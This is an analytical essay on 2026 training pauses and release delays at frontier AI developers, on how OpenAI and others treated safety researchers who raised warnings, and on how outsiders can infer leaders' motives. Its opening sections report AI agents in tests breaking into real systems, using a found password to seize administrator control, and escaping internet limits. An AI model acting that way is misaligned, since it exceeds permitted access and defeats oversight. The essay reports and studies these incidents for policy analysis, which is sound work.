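Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company was alarmed because four models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them, while trying to complete an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of an outsider's system. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that the training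 pause had lasted several weeks, so it was apparently temporary.

Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. It is unclear how long Meta waited or what the delay cost.

Google had an accident similar to those at OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't announce a comparable pause, and it doesn't seem to have slowed its releases. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google could still have privately delayed another model.

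### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI had to stop again within a month of restarting its largest run. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided never to resume training the one that had escaped. Earlier on the day it announced this, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed two US government websites, and it also admitted that day that they had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

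OpenAI said it would end its pause only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It is unclear whether the pause had ended by then.

That cost may have been lower than usual. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had so little spare computing power in September that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that is turning customers away can use at least some of the chips freed by a training pause to serve them, so the pause costs it less than it would if computing power were plentiful. Abandoning a partly trained model is still a loss, however, and there is no evidence that OpenAI paused because it was short of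 computing power.

A few days later, OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model didn't reliably stay within its instructions. The company made this decision before the public could discover the fault. It had released a different model on 22 September, so it wasn't holding back every release.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's first essay on slowing down, published on 12 September, committed Anthropic only to letting outsiders observe it. The steps that would slow the company down depended on an exemption from competition law and on talks between governments. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days after that.

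The second essay, on 30 November, did contain delays that Anthropic had imposed on itself. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, opens by treating a training delay and a release delay as one, but the passage that Johnson quotes from Amodei describes separate decisions about release and internal use:

- Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.
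- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It began trying a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances the frontier can help to develop more powerful successors.

The six-week figure applies only to the first of these. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, and the 14-day wait doesn't apply to safety work. The training delay was still in effect in early December.

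The delay may not have been news to investors. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The similar length and purpose suggest that this was the same delay, though Anthropic hasn't clearly said so. If it was, people who bought shares in November could already have known about most of it, and the jump in the share price on 30 November is even weaker evidence that investors welcomed the decision.

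Freedom Bunker repeats a social media user's accusation that Anthropic missed its schedule and then presented the delay as moral restraint. Anthropic had already given security as the reason in its prospectus, five weeks before the essay, and companies can be liable to investors for false statements in a prospectus. That makes it less likely that the reason was purely invented. But large projects often fall behind for several reasons at once, and outsiders can't tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November.

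The significance of a six-week delay also depends on how fast Anthropic is working. The evaluator METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. If Anthropic kept up that speed for a year but stopped all work for six weeks, it would still make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed. A pretraining delay stops much less than all work, so it is small for someone worried about the overall pace. But a rival working at the same speed could gain a good deal of ground in six weeks.

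### Computing power and staff

A company can also move chips and people from other work to safety. Developers have published or leaked several figures for this, but they aren't directly comparable because each is a share of a different total.

| Developer and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% | A promised share of the computing power secured by that date, for use over four years |
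| Anthropic, July 2026 | About 6% | Safety work's share of the computing power used for AI research in one sample week |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 5 to 10% | A reported shift of resources towards safety |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About 20% | The extra computing that its new monitoring requires, by Constantin's account |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Dozens of people, then more than 100 | Technical staff moved, or about to move, to alignment, security and related work |

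OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to a new "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which was to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The promise did not cover capacity added later, so if OpenAI's total had tripled every year, the promised amount would have fallen from 20% of it in the first year to less than 1% in the fourth. Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never come close to getting its share and that leaders had repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after Sutskever and Leike left.

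Anthropic's 6% is a measurement, which makes it more informative than a promise, but it covers a single week and leaves out the computing power that serves customers. If a company uses 60 of its 100 units of computing power for customers and 40 for research, 6% of the research share is 2.4 units. A rival with the same total that devoted 5% of *all* its computing power to safety would use 5 units, about twice as much, despite reporting a smaller percentage.

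The reported 5 to 10% at OpenAI is even harder to use because it measures a shift, not the total. A company that started with almost no safety work could report the same shift as one that started with plenty. Monitoring is an ongoing expense that grows with the use of a company's agents, and it may produce no new research. So none of these percentages shows which company is more careful.

A developer can also report a much larger share of safety work if it includes training on human feedback, as Delaney and colleagues did, than if it counts only work with no commercial use. Hindustan Times noted that Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" in its prospectus without saying how much it spent.

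Staff numbers are useful evidence because a researcher who moves to safety work has to stop doing something else. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic is moving people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models efficiently). These teams help advance the company's frontier models, so the move probably slows that development as well as helping safety work. Some of the new work also protects the company by making it harder to steal the model weights, its most valuable property.

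### Why the timing settles little

Most of the 2026 delays came after the Hugging Face attack became public. That timing would fit if leaders had learned from the accidents, but also if they feared new laws or wanted to reassure investors before selling shares.

New laws looked more likely by the end of the year. Johnson describes a midterm election in early November shaped partly by a backlash against AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, the month Anthropic plans to start its delayed training run. A company that expected Congress to act would have had good reason to show it was already careful.

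Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a safety advocacy organisation, suspects a related motive. In an Associated Press article that the Los Angeles Times carried in September, he called the companies' talk a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for action. That motive would explain small voluntary steps and vague promises, but it fits Amodei's second essay less well. A company trying to weaken demand for regulation would be unlikely to ask for compulsory testing and a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the wait it is trying out.

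The share sale is a weaker explanation than it first appears. OpenAI announced its broadest pause in September, the same month Sam Altman said the company wouldn't go public in 2026. It still needed private investors, though, and may have wanted to reassure them. Anthropic announced its delays 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised $81 billion. If it had been cautious only to attract buyers, it would have had less reason to continue.

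Investors also reacted badly to the idea of slowing down. Hindustan Times reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies dominated by technology, lost more than $600 billion on 14 and 15 September, just after Amodei's first essay, as traders feared lower spending on chips. Prices recovered partly because Amodei and Altman stressed that a slower pace wouldn't mean less investment. Much of the loss fell on other companies, but it suggests that chief executives who want to please the stock market have a reason to promise safety without promising to buy fewer chips.

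The details of a pause are more informative than its date. A company learning from an accident should stop the activity that went wrong and restart it once the cause is fixed. OpenAI's pauses only partly fit this pattern. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and about three weeks later an agent in training reached the internet without permission. Either the August repairs didn't cover that route or the company had resumed some of its work too soon. Its decision to abandon the model is better evidence of learning, because a company that wanted only good publicity could have waited a few weeks and carried on.

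### How the explanations fare

Each of the five explanations predicted something about when developers would accept a cost, and each has at least one awkward case.

| Explanation | What it predicted | Decision that fits well | Decision that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, investors and governments decide | Developers wait when waiting is cheap or rivals must wait too | Anthropic makes its pause pledge depend on its lead | Anthropic holds back Claude in 2022 |
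| Safety already pays | Developers fix what customers notice, without needing a law | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI fails to deliver computing power for alignment |
| Formal control decides | Developers with independent guardians wait more | OpenAI and Anthropic announce more pauses than Google | Meta delays a model under its founder's control |
| Internal culture decides | Developers act after accidents, having missed earlier warnings | OpenAI pauses in August and again in September | Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge |
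| Leaders believe what suits them | Leaders admit a general danger but find their own models safe enough | Anthropic releases two models soon after calling for a slower pace | Anthropic finds its own classifiers inadequate |

Competition explains the withdrawal of promises better than it explains the delays. Anthropic delayed for six weeks when rivals were close behind and no law required it to. Defenders of the competition explanation can answer that the company had just raised a great deal of money and expected laws that would slow everyone, so waiting hurt it less than usual. Google faced the same prospect of regulation and had more money of its own, but announced nothing similar. Johnson also read the essay as suggesting that Anthropic wouldn't stand by while competitors overtook it. The delay therefore shows that a company's position doesn't fully determine what it does, but it doesn't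 show that Anthropic would make a much larger sacrifice.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their delays were costly, and both want shared rules. Leaders wouldn't need to describe safety as a sacrifice if it were already profitable. But part of what looks like sacrifice is ordinary product quality and security, because customers have good reason to want a model that stays within its instructions, and any company wants to protect its weights from theft. Misuse classifiers are harder to explain this way, because they mainly protect people who never bought the product.

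Recruitment might offset some of the cost. Amodei writes that he asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may mention a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of its appeal. If Amodei is right, a delay could attract researchers even while it loses sales, but the only evidence so far is his own account.

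The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence for the influence of formal control than their number suggests. Public accounts credit company leaders with these decisions, and none credits Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee with ordering a pause. Those bodies may have influenced leaders privately. But Anthropic had the same trust when it weakened its pledge in February and when it announced the delay in November. Between those dates, the stock market listing strengthened the founders' control and gave Amodei more protection from impatient shareholders. If the October filing describes the same delay, however, Anthropic had decided on it before the listing.

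The culture view fits OpenAI's sequence of accident, pause, restart and second accident well. It also fits how the companies found their break-ins, since Anthropic discovered its own only after a rival's accident prompted it to look. The view explains much less about Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge or the fate of OpenAI's superalignment team, because in both cases leaders knew about the safety concern and chose something else. GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of exception, because the bad news reached the people who could act on it, and they did so before the release.

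People who think leaders believe what suits them can point to Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that it couldn't. A promise that depends only on a leader's own judgement is easy to make, and the leader may never have to act on it. But Amodei has also admitted that Anthropic's classifiers weren't good enough and held back products because of it, and OpenAI's staff reached an unwelcome conclusion about their own model. Leaders who always believed what suited them would have found both the classifiers and the model acceptable. Any self-deception must therefore be selective, and perhaps stronger about whether to build powerful AI at all than about whether a particular model is ready.

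Anthropic and OpenAI have been more willing to delay their work by a few weeks than to accept an obligation they couldn't later escape. Anthropic waited in 2022, promised to wait in future, withdrew the unconditional promise and then waited again. OpenAI paused its training twice in 2026 but never delivered the computing power it had promised in 2023. Competition helps to explain this. A company can choose a short delay when the delay would do it little harm, but it might have to keep an unconditional promise when a rival is about to overtake it. Leaders who trust their own judgement would also prefer to decide each case themselves.

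Anthropic's decision in January will be a harder test than the original delay. If a rival releases a stronger model in the meantime, another extension would hurt Anthropic more than the first six weeks did. Extending the delay anyway would be strong evidence against the view that competition decides what developers do. Starting on time would be less informative, since the safety work may have gone well.

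## How developers treat employees who raise warnings

Leaders deciding whether a model is ready rely on staff to report its problems, and staff notice how the last person who did so was treated. The five explanations differ on how that person is likely to be treated. If culture is the main factor, warnings get lost before they reach leaders. If leaders believe what suits them, the warnings reach them, but they come to regard employees who keep raising concerns as difficult or disloyal. If formal control is the main factor, employees should do better where they can reach a board or trust without going through the chief executive. Competition gives a company a reason to punish anyone who leaks its secrets, but no particular reason to punish employees for raising warnings. A company that makes money from safety should want to keep the people who are good at it.

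### Shares in exchange for silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. People who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned, and people who signed couldn't reveal that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company's governance team that spring, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Because the promise was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees who didn't criticise OpenAI had been happy there or had signed.

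Within days of Vox revealing the terms in May, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested equity. Sam Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the terms, according to The Decoder's *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics*. Vox soon published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely. OpenAI gave up the terms so quickly that it evidently didn't need them to protect trade secrets, which its ordinary confidentiality agreements already covered.

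In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They made four requests, which Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, lists:

- no agreements that stop former employees from criticising a company
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board and to regulators
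- a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay secret
- no retaliation against people who go public after the official channels have failed them

Several OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details. They did give few, but they were protesting partly against confidentiality, and readers couldn't tell whether they knew something alarming that they weren't free to reveal.

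Kokotajlo says he urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman seemed to agree but changed very little. He also told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of human-level AI. When the board's lawyers investigated Altman after his dismissal and return, employees had no confidential way to give them information, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, so anyone who gave evidence against Altman risked him finding out.

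### What an employee risks by speaking

Equity gives a company influence over former staff even without a formal threat. Shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, so people who have left still depend on its goodwill. A stock market listing weakens that influence, because former employees can eventually sell to anyone. But people who resign generally lose their unvested shares.

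Some foreign employees also need their job to stay in the country. A worker in the United States on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Resigning over a worrying model is therefore harder for them than for an equally worried citizen with savings.

Confidentiality affects what employees can say as well as whether they speak. Those who know most about a particular danger usually learned about it from confidential documents, and some of that information would help rivals or attackers. Public warnings therefore tend to be general, which makes them easy to dismiss.

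Many employees also stay because they hope to do more good from inside. Suppose an employee who stays has a 2% chance each year of changing an important safety decision, while resigning publicly has a 5% chance of changing one. Staying for three years is slightly better, at about 6%. But the same calculation will favour staying every year, so an employee who relies on it may never speak out, even if the company is becoming more dangerous. The 2% is also the employee's own estimate, and employees whose shares are still vesting have a financial reason to believe it.

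### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over information they had allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Each of the three gives a different reason for the dismissal.

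| Researcher | Work | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Helped investigate the attack; sought a commitment across companies to keep models open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
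| Wang | Safety research; coined "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked |

On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory groups. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI's newest model, and wrote that they had followed the company's working norms at the time. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside researchers. Financial Express quotes their warning that "fear and unclear rules" could stifle safety work.

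OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the full statement, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), the company also alleged a significant breach of trust that went beyond anything in the letter. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes, and generally kept employment matters private. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company also agreed with their recommendations.

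A later *Journal* investigation, carried in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, explains how the case began. After The Information's article appeared on 1 September, OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff questioned several employees, including these three, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing secrets to The Information, which Greenblatt denies. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

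### How far the evidence goes

The leak inquiry supports OpenAI's account. A company with close competitors has a strong reason to protect its technical secrets, whatever it thinks of the people who might have leaked them. OpenAI had also put Korbak on the team that worked with METR and, by Balesni's account, had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. A company that wanted to keep its safety researchers away from outsiders would be unlikely to do either. Other critics have kept their jobs, including Joshua Achiam, who publicly agreed with the core of David Robinson's critique of OpenAI's culture.

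Wiblin thinks the stated reasons look like a pretext, because they were weak and differed for each person even though they were all dismissed at the same time. The differences alone don't prove much, since an investigator who looked closely at three people's conduct could easily find three different breaches. But a search like that might find something against almost anyone who worked with outsiders. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved Signal, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

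Wang's case is the hardest to explain. She says she opened one sensitive email by mistake in September, told the executive at once and didn't share the contents with anyone. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so the offence must have been something else, but OpenAI hasn't publicly said what.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone who caused less trouble. Korbak had argued internally that METR wasn't getting enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. The Associated Press (2026) quotes a post on X in which Balesni said he believed they were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI's leaders could have seen the same conduct as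 carelessness with secrets.

The most useful missing fact is how OpenAI treated people who broke the same rules but had raised no concerns. It questioned others in the leak inquiry, but the public doesn't know what they had done or whether they kept their jobs. The public also doesn't know who leaked to The Information, or whether any director saw the evidence before the dismissals. The three say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI wants to keep employment matters private, which is a fair reason not to publish an explanation but hardly justifies withholding one from the people it dismissed.

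The dismissals could discourage warnings even if they were justified. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can only be sure of avoiding it by talking less to outsiders. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His evidence is secondhand, and he has an interest in the matter, but frightened employees are unlikely to say so publicly. The three had feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR, but it continued to do so.

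Culture in Vaughan's sense explains little here, because the warnings had reached OpenAI's leaders. Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and the chief scientist was in the internal channel where he shared an earlier proposal. The case is also discouraging for people who trust formal control, because according to the letter, Balesni had support from directors as well as executives and still lost his job. The Safety and Security Committee could address much of the suspicion without revealing secrets if it read the investigation file and reported whether the penalties matched those for similar breaches.

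### Earlier dismissals

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers from its superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback, and that a memo about poor security that he shared with directors contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his concerns were the reason.

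In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern but note that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

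Six people are too few to establish a pattern in a company with thousands of employees. Safety researchers also have more reason than most staff to share their work with outsiders, so a company that enforced its confidentiality rules strictly and fairly could still dismiss a disproportionate number of them. The repeated cases are a good reason for OpenAI to write down what its researchers may share and with whom, as Korbak has asked companies to do.

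### The July letter and Coxon's resignation

Employees faced much less danger when they spoke together. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, staff at the main AI developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. It had more than 1,100 signatures when it appeared, compared with 13 on the 2024 letter. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Wang also signed, but with so many other signatories, her signature alone is unlikely to be why she was dismissed.

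The larger number probably reflects greater worry, but signing had also become safer. No developer could dismiss hundreds of its researchers without wrecking itself, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023. The request was also easier for employers to accept because an international slowdown would restrain their rivals too, whereas Korbak wanted OpenAI to give outsiders more access whether or not its rivals did. So the letter shows that employees can safely support a policy their employers can tolerate, but it offers little evidence of what would happen to someone who opposed a particular launch.

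Jacob Coxon took a greater personal risk in September when he resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. METR's report on how OpenAI's agents had behaved had shaken him, and he called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". Soon after he resigned, Amodei and Altman both endorsed slowing frontier AI development. His resignation may have influenced them, although the July letter and the attack had already put them under pressure.

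Anthropic's treatment of the colleagues who supported Coxon is more informative than his departure. Evan Hubinger publicly backed the warning while leading one of the company's research teams, which is good evidence that Anthropic's staff can discuss the general danger openly. But Amodei says much the same about the danger, so a harder test would be an employee publicly opposing something Anthropic's leaders wanted, such as the draft bill that leaked in October. Wiblin argues that the company promoted the bill so quietly that insiders had little chance to object.

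### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's disclosure law, SB 53, has protected only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger from a *catastrophic risk* if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. A catastrophic risk has to meet the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which Anthropic borrowed for its draft bill. SB 53 also protects these employees when they report that a developer has broken the law's own requirements.

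The threshold leaves out most near misses. If an OpenAI engineer had warned in June that agents in a test might break into another company, SB 53 would have protected the warning only if the engineer reasonably expected a disaster of that size or thought OpenAI was breaking the law. Yet small warnings like this are the easiest for a developer to act on.

Legal protection also depends on whom an employee tells. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't mention journalists or private evaluators such as METR. Korbak's conversations with METR are therefore probably not protected, but the concerns he raised internally might be. If an employee in a dispute like the one at OpenAI showed that a protected warning contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove in court, by clear and convincing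 evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

Other protection depends on where people work and what they report. Sayidali and colleagues note that most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees. Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 may also protect its staff if they report that the company has misled shareholders, which might include misleading them about a safety risk.

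Congress has been considering a broader law since May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors at AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would not have to show that anyone had broken a law or that a catastrophe was likely. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed adding similar protections to the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December.

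Even a strong law would remove only some of the risks an employee takes by raising a warning. A court can award back pay years later, but it can't easily restore a researcher's influence over a model the company has already released, and the researcher's visa may run out long before the case ends.

### People who say nothing

Counting public warnings is a poor way to compare companies. Suppose 20 employees at one developer have serious concerns. Its leaders resolve the concerns of 15, and two of the other five feel safe enough to speak publicly. At a second developer, 100 employees have serious concerns, the leaders resolve none, and all but two are too afraid to speak publicly. Outsiders see two public warnings at each company, although the second has 20 times as many dissatisfied employees.

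OpenAI has had more public disputes of this kind than Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. This may be because it treats critics worse, or because it has hired more people who care about catastrophic risk and attracted more reporters. Its staff also became freer to speak after it dropped the exit agreements, which included a promise never to criticise the company. Robinson's essay in October 2026 would have broken that promise.

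California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and to tell directors about the reports at least every three months. Companies don't have to publish how many reports they receive. But from January 2027, the state's attorney general has to issue a yearly summary of the reports that employees make to the state, which will give outsiders a first, partial count of warnings that never reached the press.

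## What outsiders can infer from public evidence

Legislators, investors and voters don't see frontier developers' meetings or internal messages, so they have to infer leaders' reasons from what their companies release, delay, publish and promise. The same act can have several causes. Leaders may ship a risky model because they underrate the danger (a perception gap), because they gain personally from speed (an agency gap), or because they correctly expect other people to bear most of the harm (an externality gap). Similarly, a company may delay a model because its leaders are careful or because its lawyers are worried.

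### How much a delay tells

An act is good evidence that leaders care about safety if leaders who don't care would rarely do the same. Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let S be the claim that a developer's leaders see safety as serving their interests. After outsiders observe an act, the probability of S becomes

P(S | act) = P(act | S) × P(S) / [P(act | S) × P(S) + P(act | not S) × P(not S)]

where P(act | S) is the chance of the act if S is true. The figures below are invented, and the outsider starts at 50%.

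| What the outsider observes | Chance if S is true | Chance if S is false | New probability of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delay after a scandal | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| A delay before anyone outside knew of the problem | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| No such early delay | 70% | 95% | 42% |

After a scandal, even leaders who are indifferent to safety have reasons to delay, such as lawsuits and angry customers, so a delay then is weak evidence that they value safety. An outsider would need seven independent delays of this kind to learn as much as from one early delay. Several delays after the same scandal aren't independent, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. As the last row shows, outsiders also can't infer much from the absence of a delay, because even leaders who value safety will often have no reason to delay.

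Most of the delays in 2026 belong in the first row, and Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 belongs in the second. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra falls between them, since the public already distrusted the company but didn't know about the model's flaw.

Early delays are weaker evidence than they seem because outsiders usually learn of them from the company. Suppose that one in five indifferent developers misses a deadline and later calls it a safety delay, while careful developers never do this. The chance of hearing about an early delay from an indifferent developer then rises from 5% to 25%, and an outsider who hears of one should raise the probability that the developer is careful only from 50% to 55%. Early delays are the strongest evidence, but nearly all their value depends on whether somebody can check the company's account.

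### Telling the three gaps apart

An outsider who is sure that leaders don't see safety as serving their interests still has to find out why. The most informative event would be a change that affects only one of the gaps.

| What changes | Perception gap | Agency gap | Externality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders get better evidence of danger, and nobody's stakes change | They wait | They ship | They ship |
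| The board ties leaders' pay to the firm's long-run value | They ship | They wait | They ship |
| The law makes the firm pay for more of the harm | They may wait | They ship, unless the firm's losses reach them | They wait |

Suppose an outsider thinks the three gaps are equally likely, and private test results then give the leaders a clear warning. If 60% of leaders with a perception gap would delay the release, compared with 10% of other leaders, then a delay raises the chance of a perception gap from 33% to 75%. If the leaders ship anyway, the chance falls to 18%. Some chance remains because leaders who believe what suits them may explain the results away.

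Real events rarely change one thing at a time, so the pauses that followed the Hugging Face attack could have come from closing any of the three gaps. OpenAI's failure to stop its test in June is more informative, because stopping would have required little sacrifice and served the company's own interest. That failure points to a perception gap, at least among the people who handled the alert.

A developer's statements about liability may help distinguish a perception gap from an externality gap. Leaders who know the danger is real, and that others would bear most of the harm, should expect strict liability to cost them a great deal and should fight it harder than leaders who sincerely think an accident is very unlikely. This test is rough, because companies also oppose liability for fear of baseless lawsuits. Court cases could provide better evidence, because courts can force a company to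 hand over emails in which its leaders discussed the risk.

Outsiders can look for signs of an agency gap in executives' share sales, since American law requires senior executives of listed companies to report their trades within days. If a company repeatedly rushed out models shortly before its executives sold, outsiders would have reason to suspect an agency gap. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders can't sell for up to 365 days after the listing, while most other existing holders have to wait up to 180. The founders have pledged most of their shares to charity, so a sale wouldn't necessarily mean they were enriching themselves.

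### What safety frameworks promise

Several organisations rate developers so that outsiders don't have to gather and interpret all the evidence themselves. One approach is to rate the safety frameworks that companies publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs this process. Scores for each criterion could range from 0%, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100%. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may".

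Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard for a young industry.

Two of the criteria are relevant to the culture view. On risk culture, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Nvidia, the chip maker, scored highest, with 75% for provisions such as regular safety drills. xAI scored 50%, partly for writing that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. On whether staff can speak up, Anthropic scored 90%. In its framework, it promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no contracts that would stop people from publicly raising safety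 concerns. xAI scored 75% and OpenAI 25%.

These scores measure what companies wrote about culture, which may have little to do with how their managers behave. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a whistleblowing policy published elsewhere did not raise a company's score. They acknowledge that the ratings could be too high for a company that breaks its promises and too low for one that does good work without describing it. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

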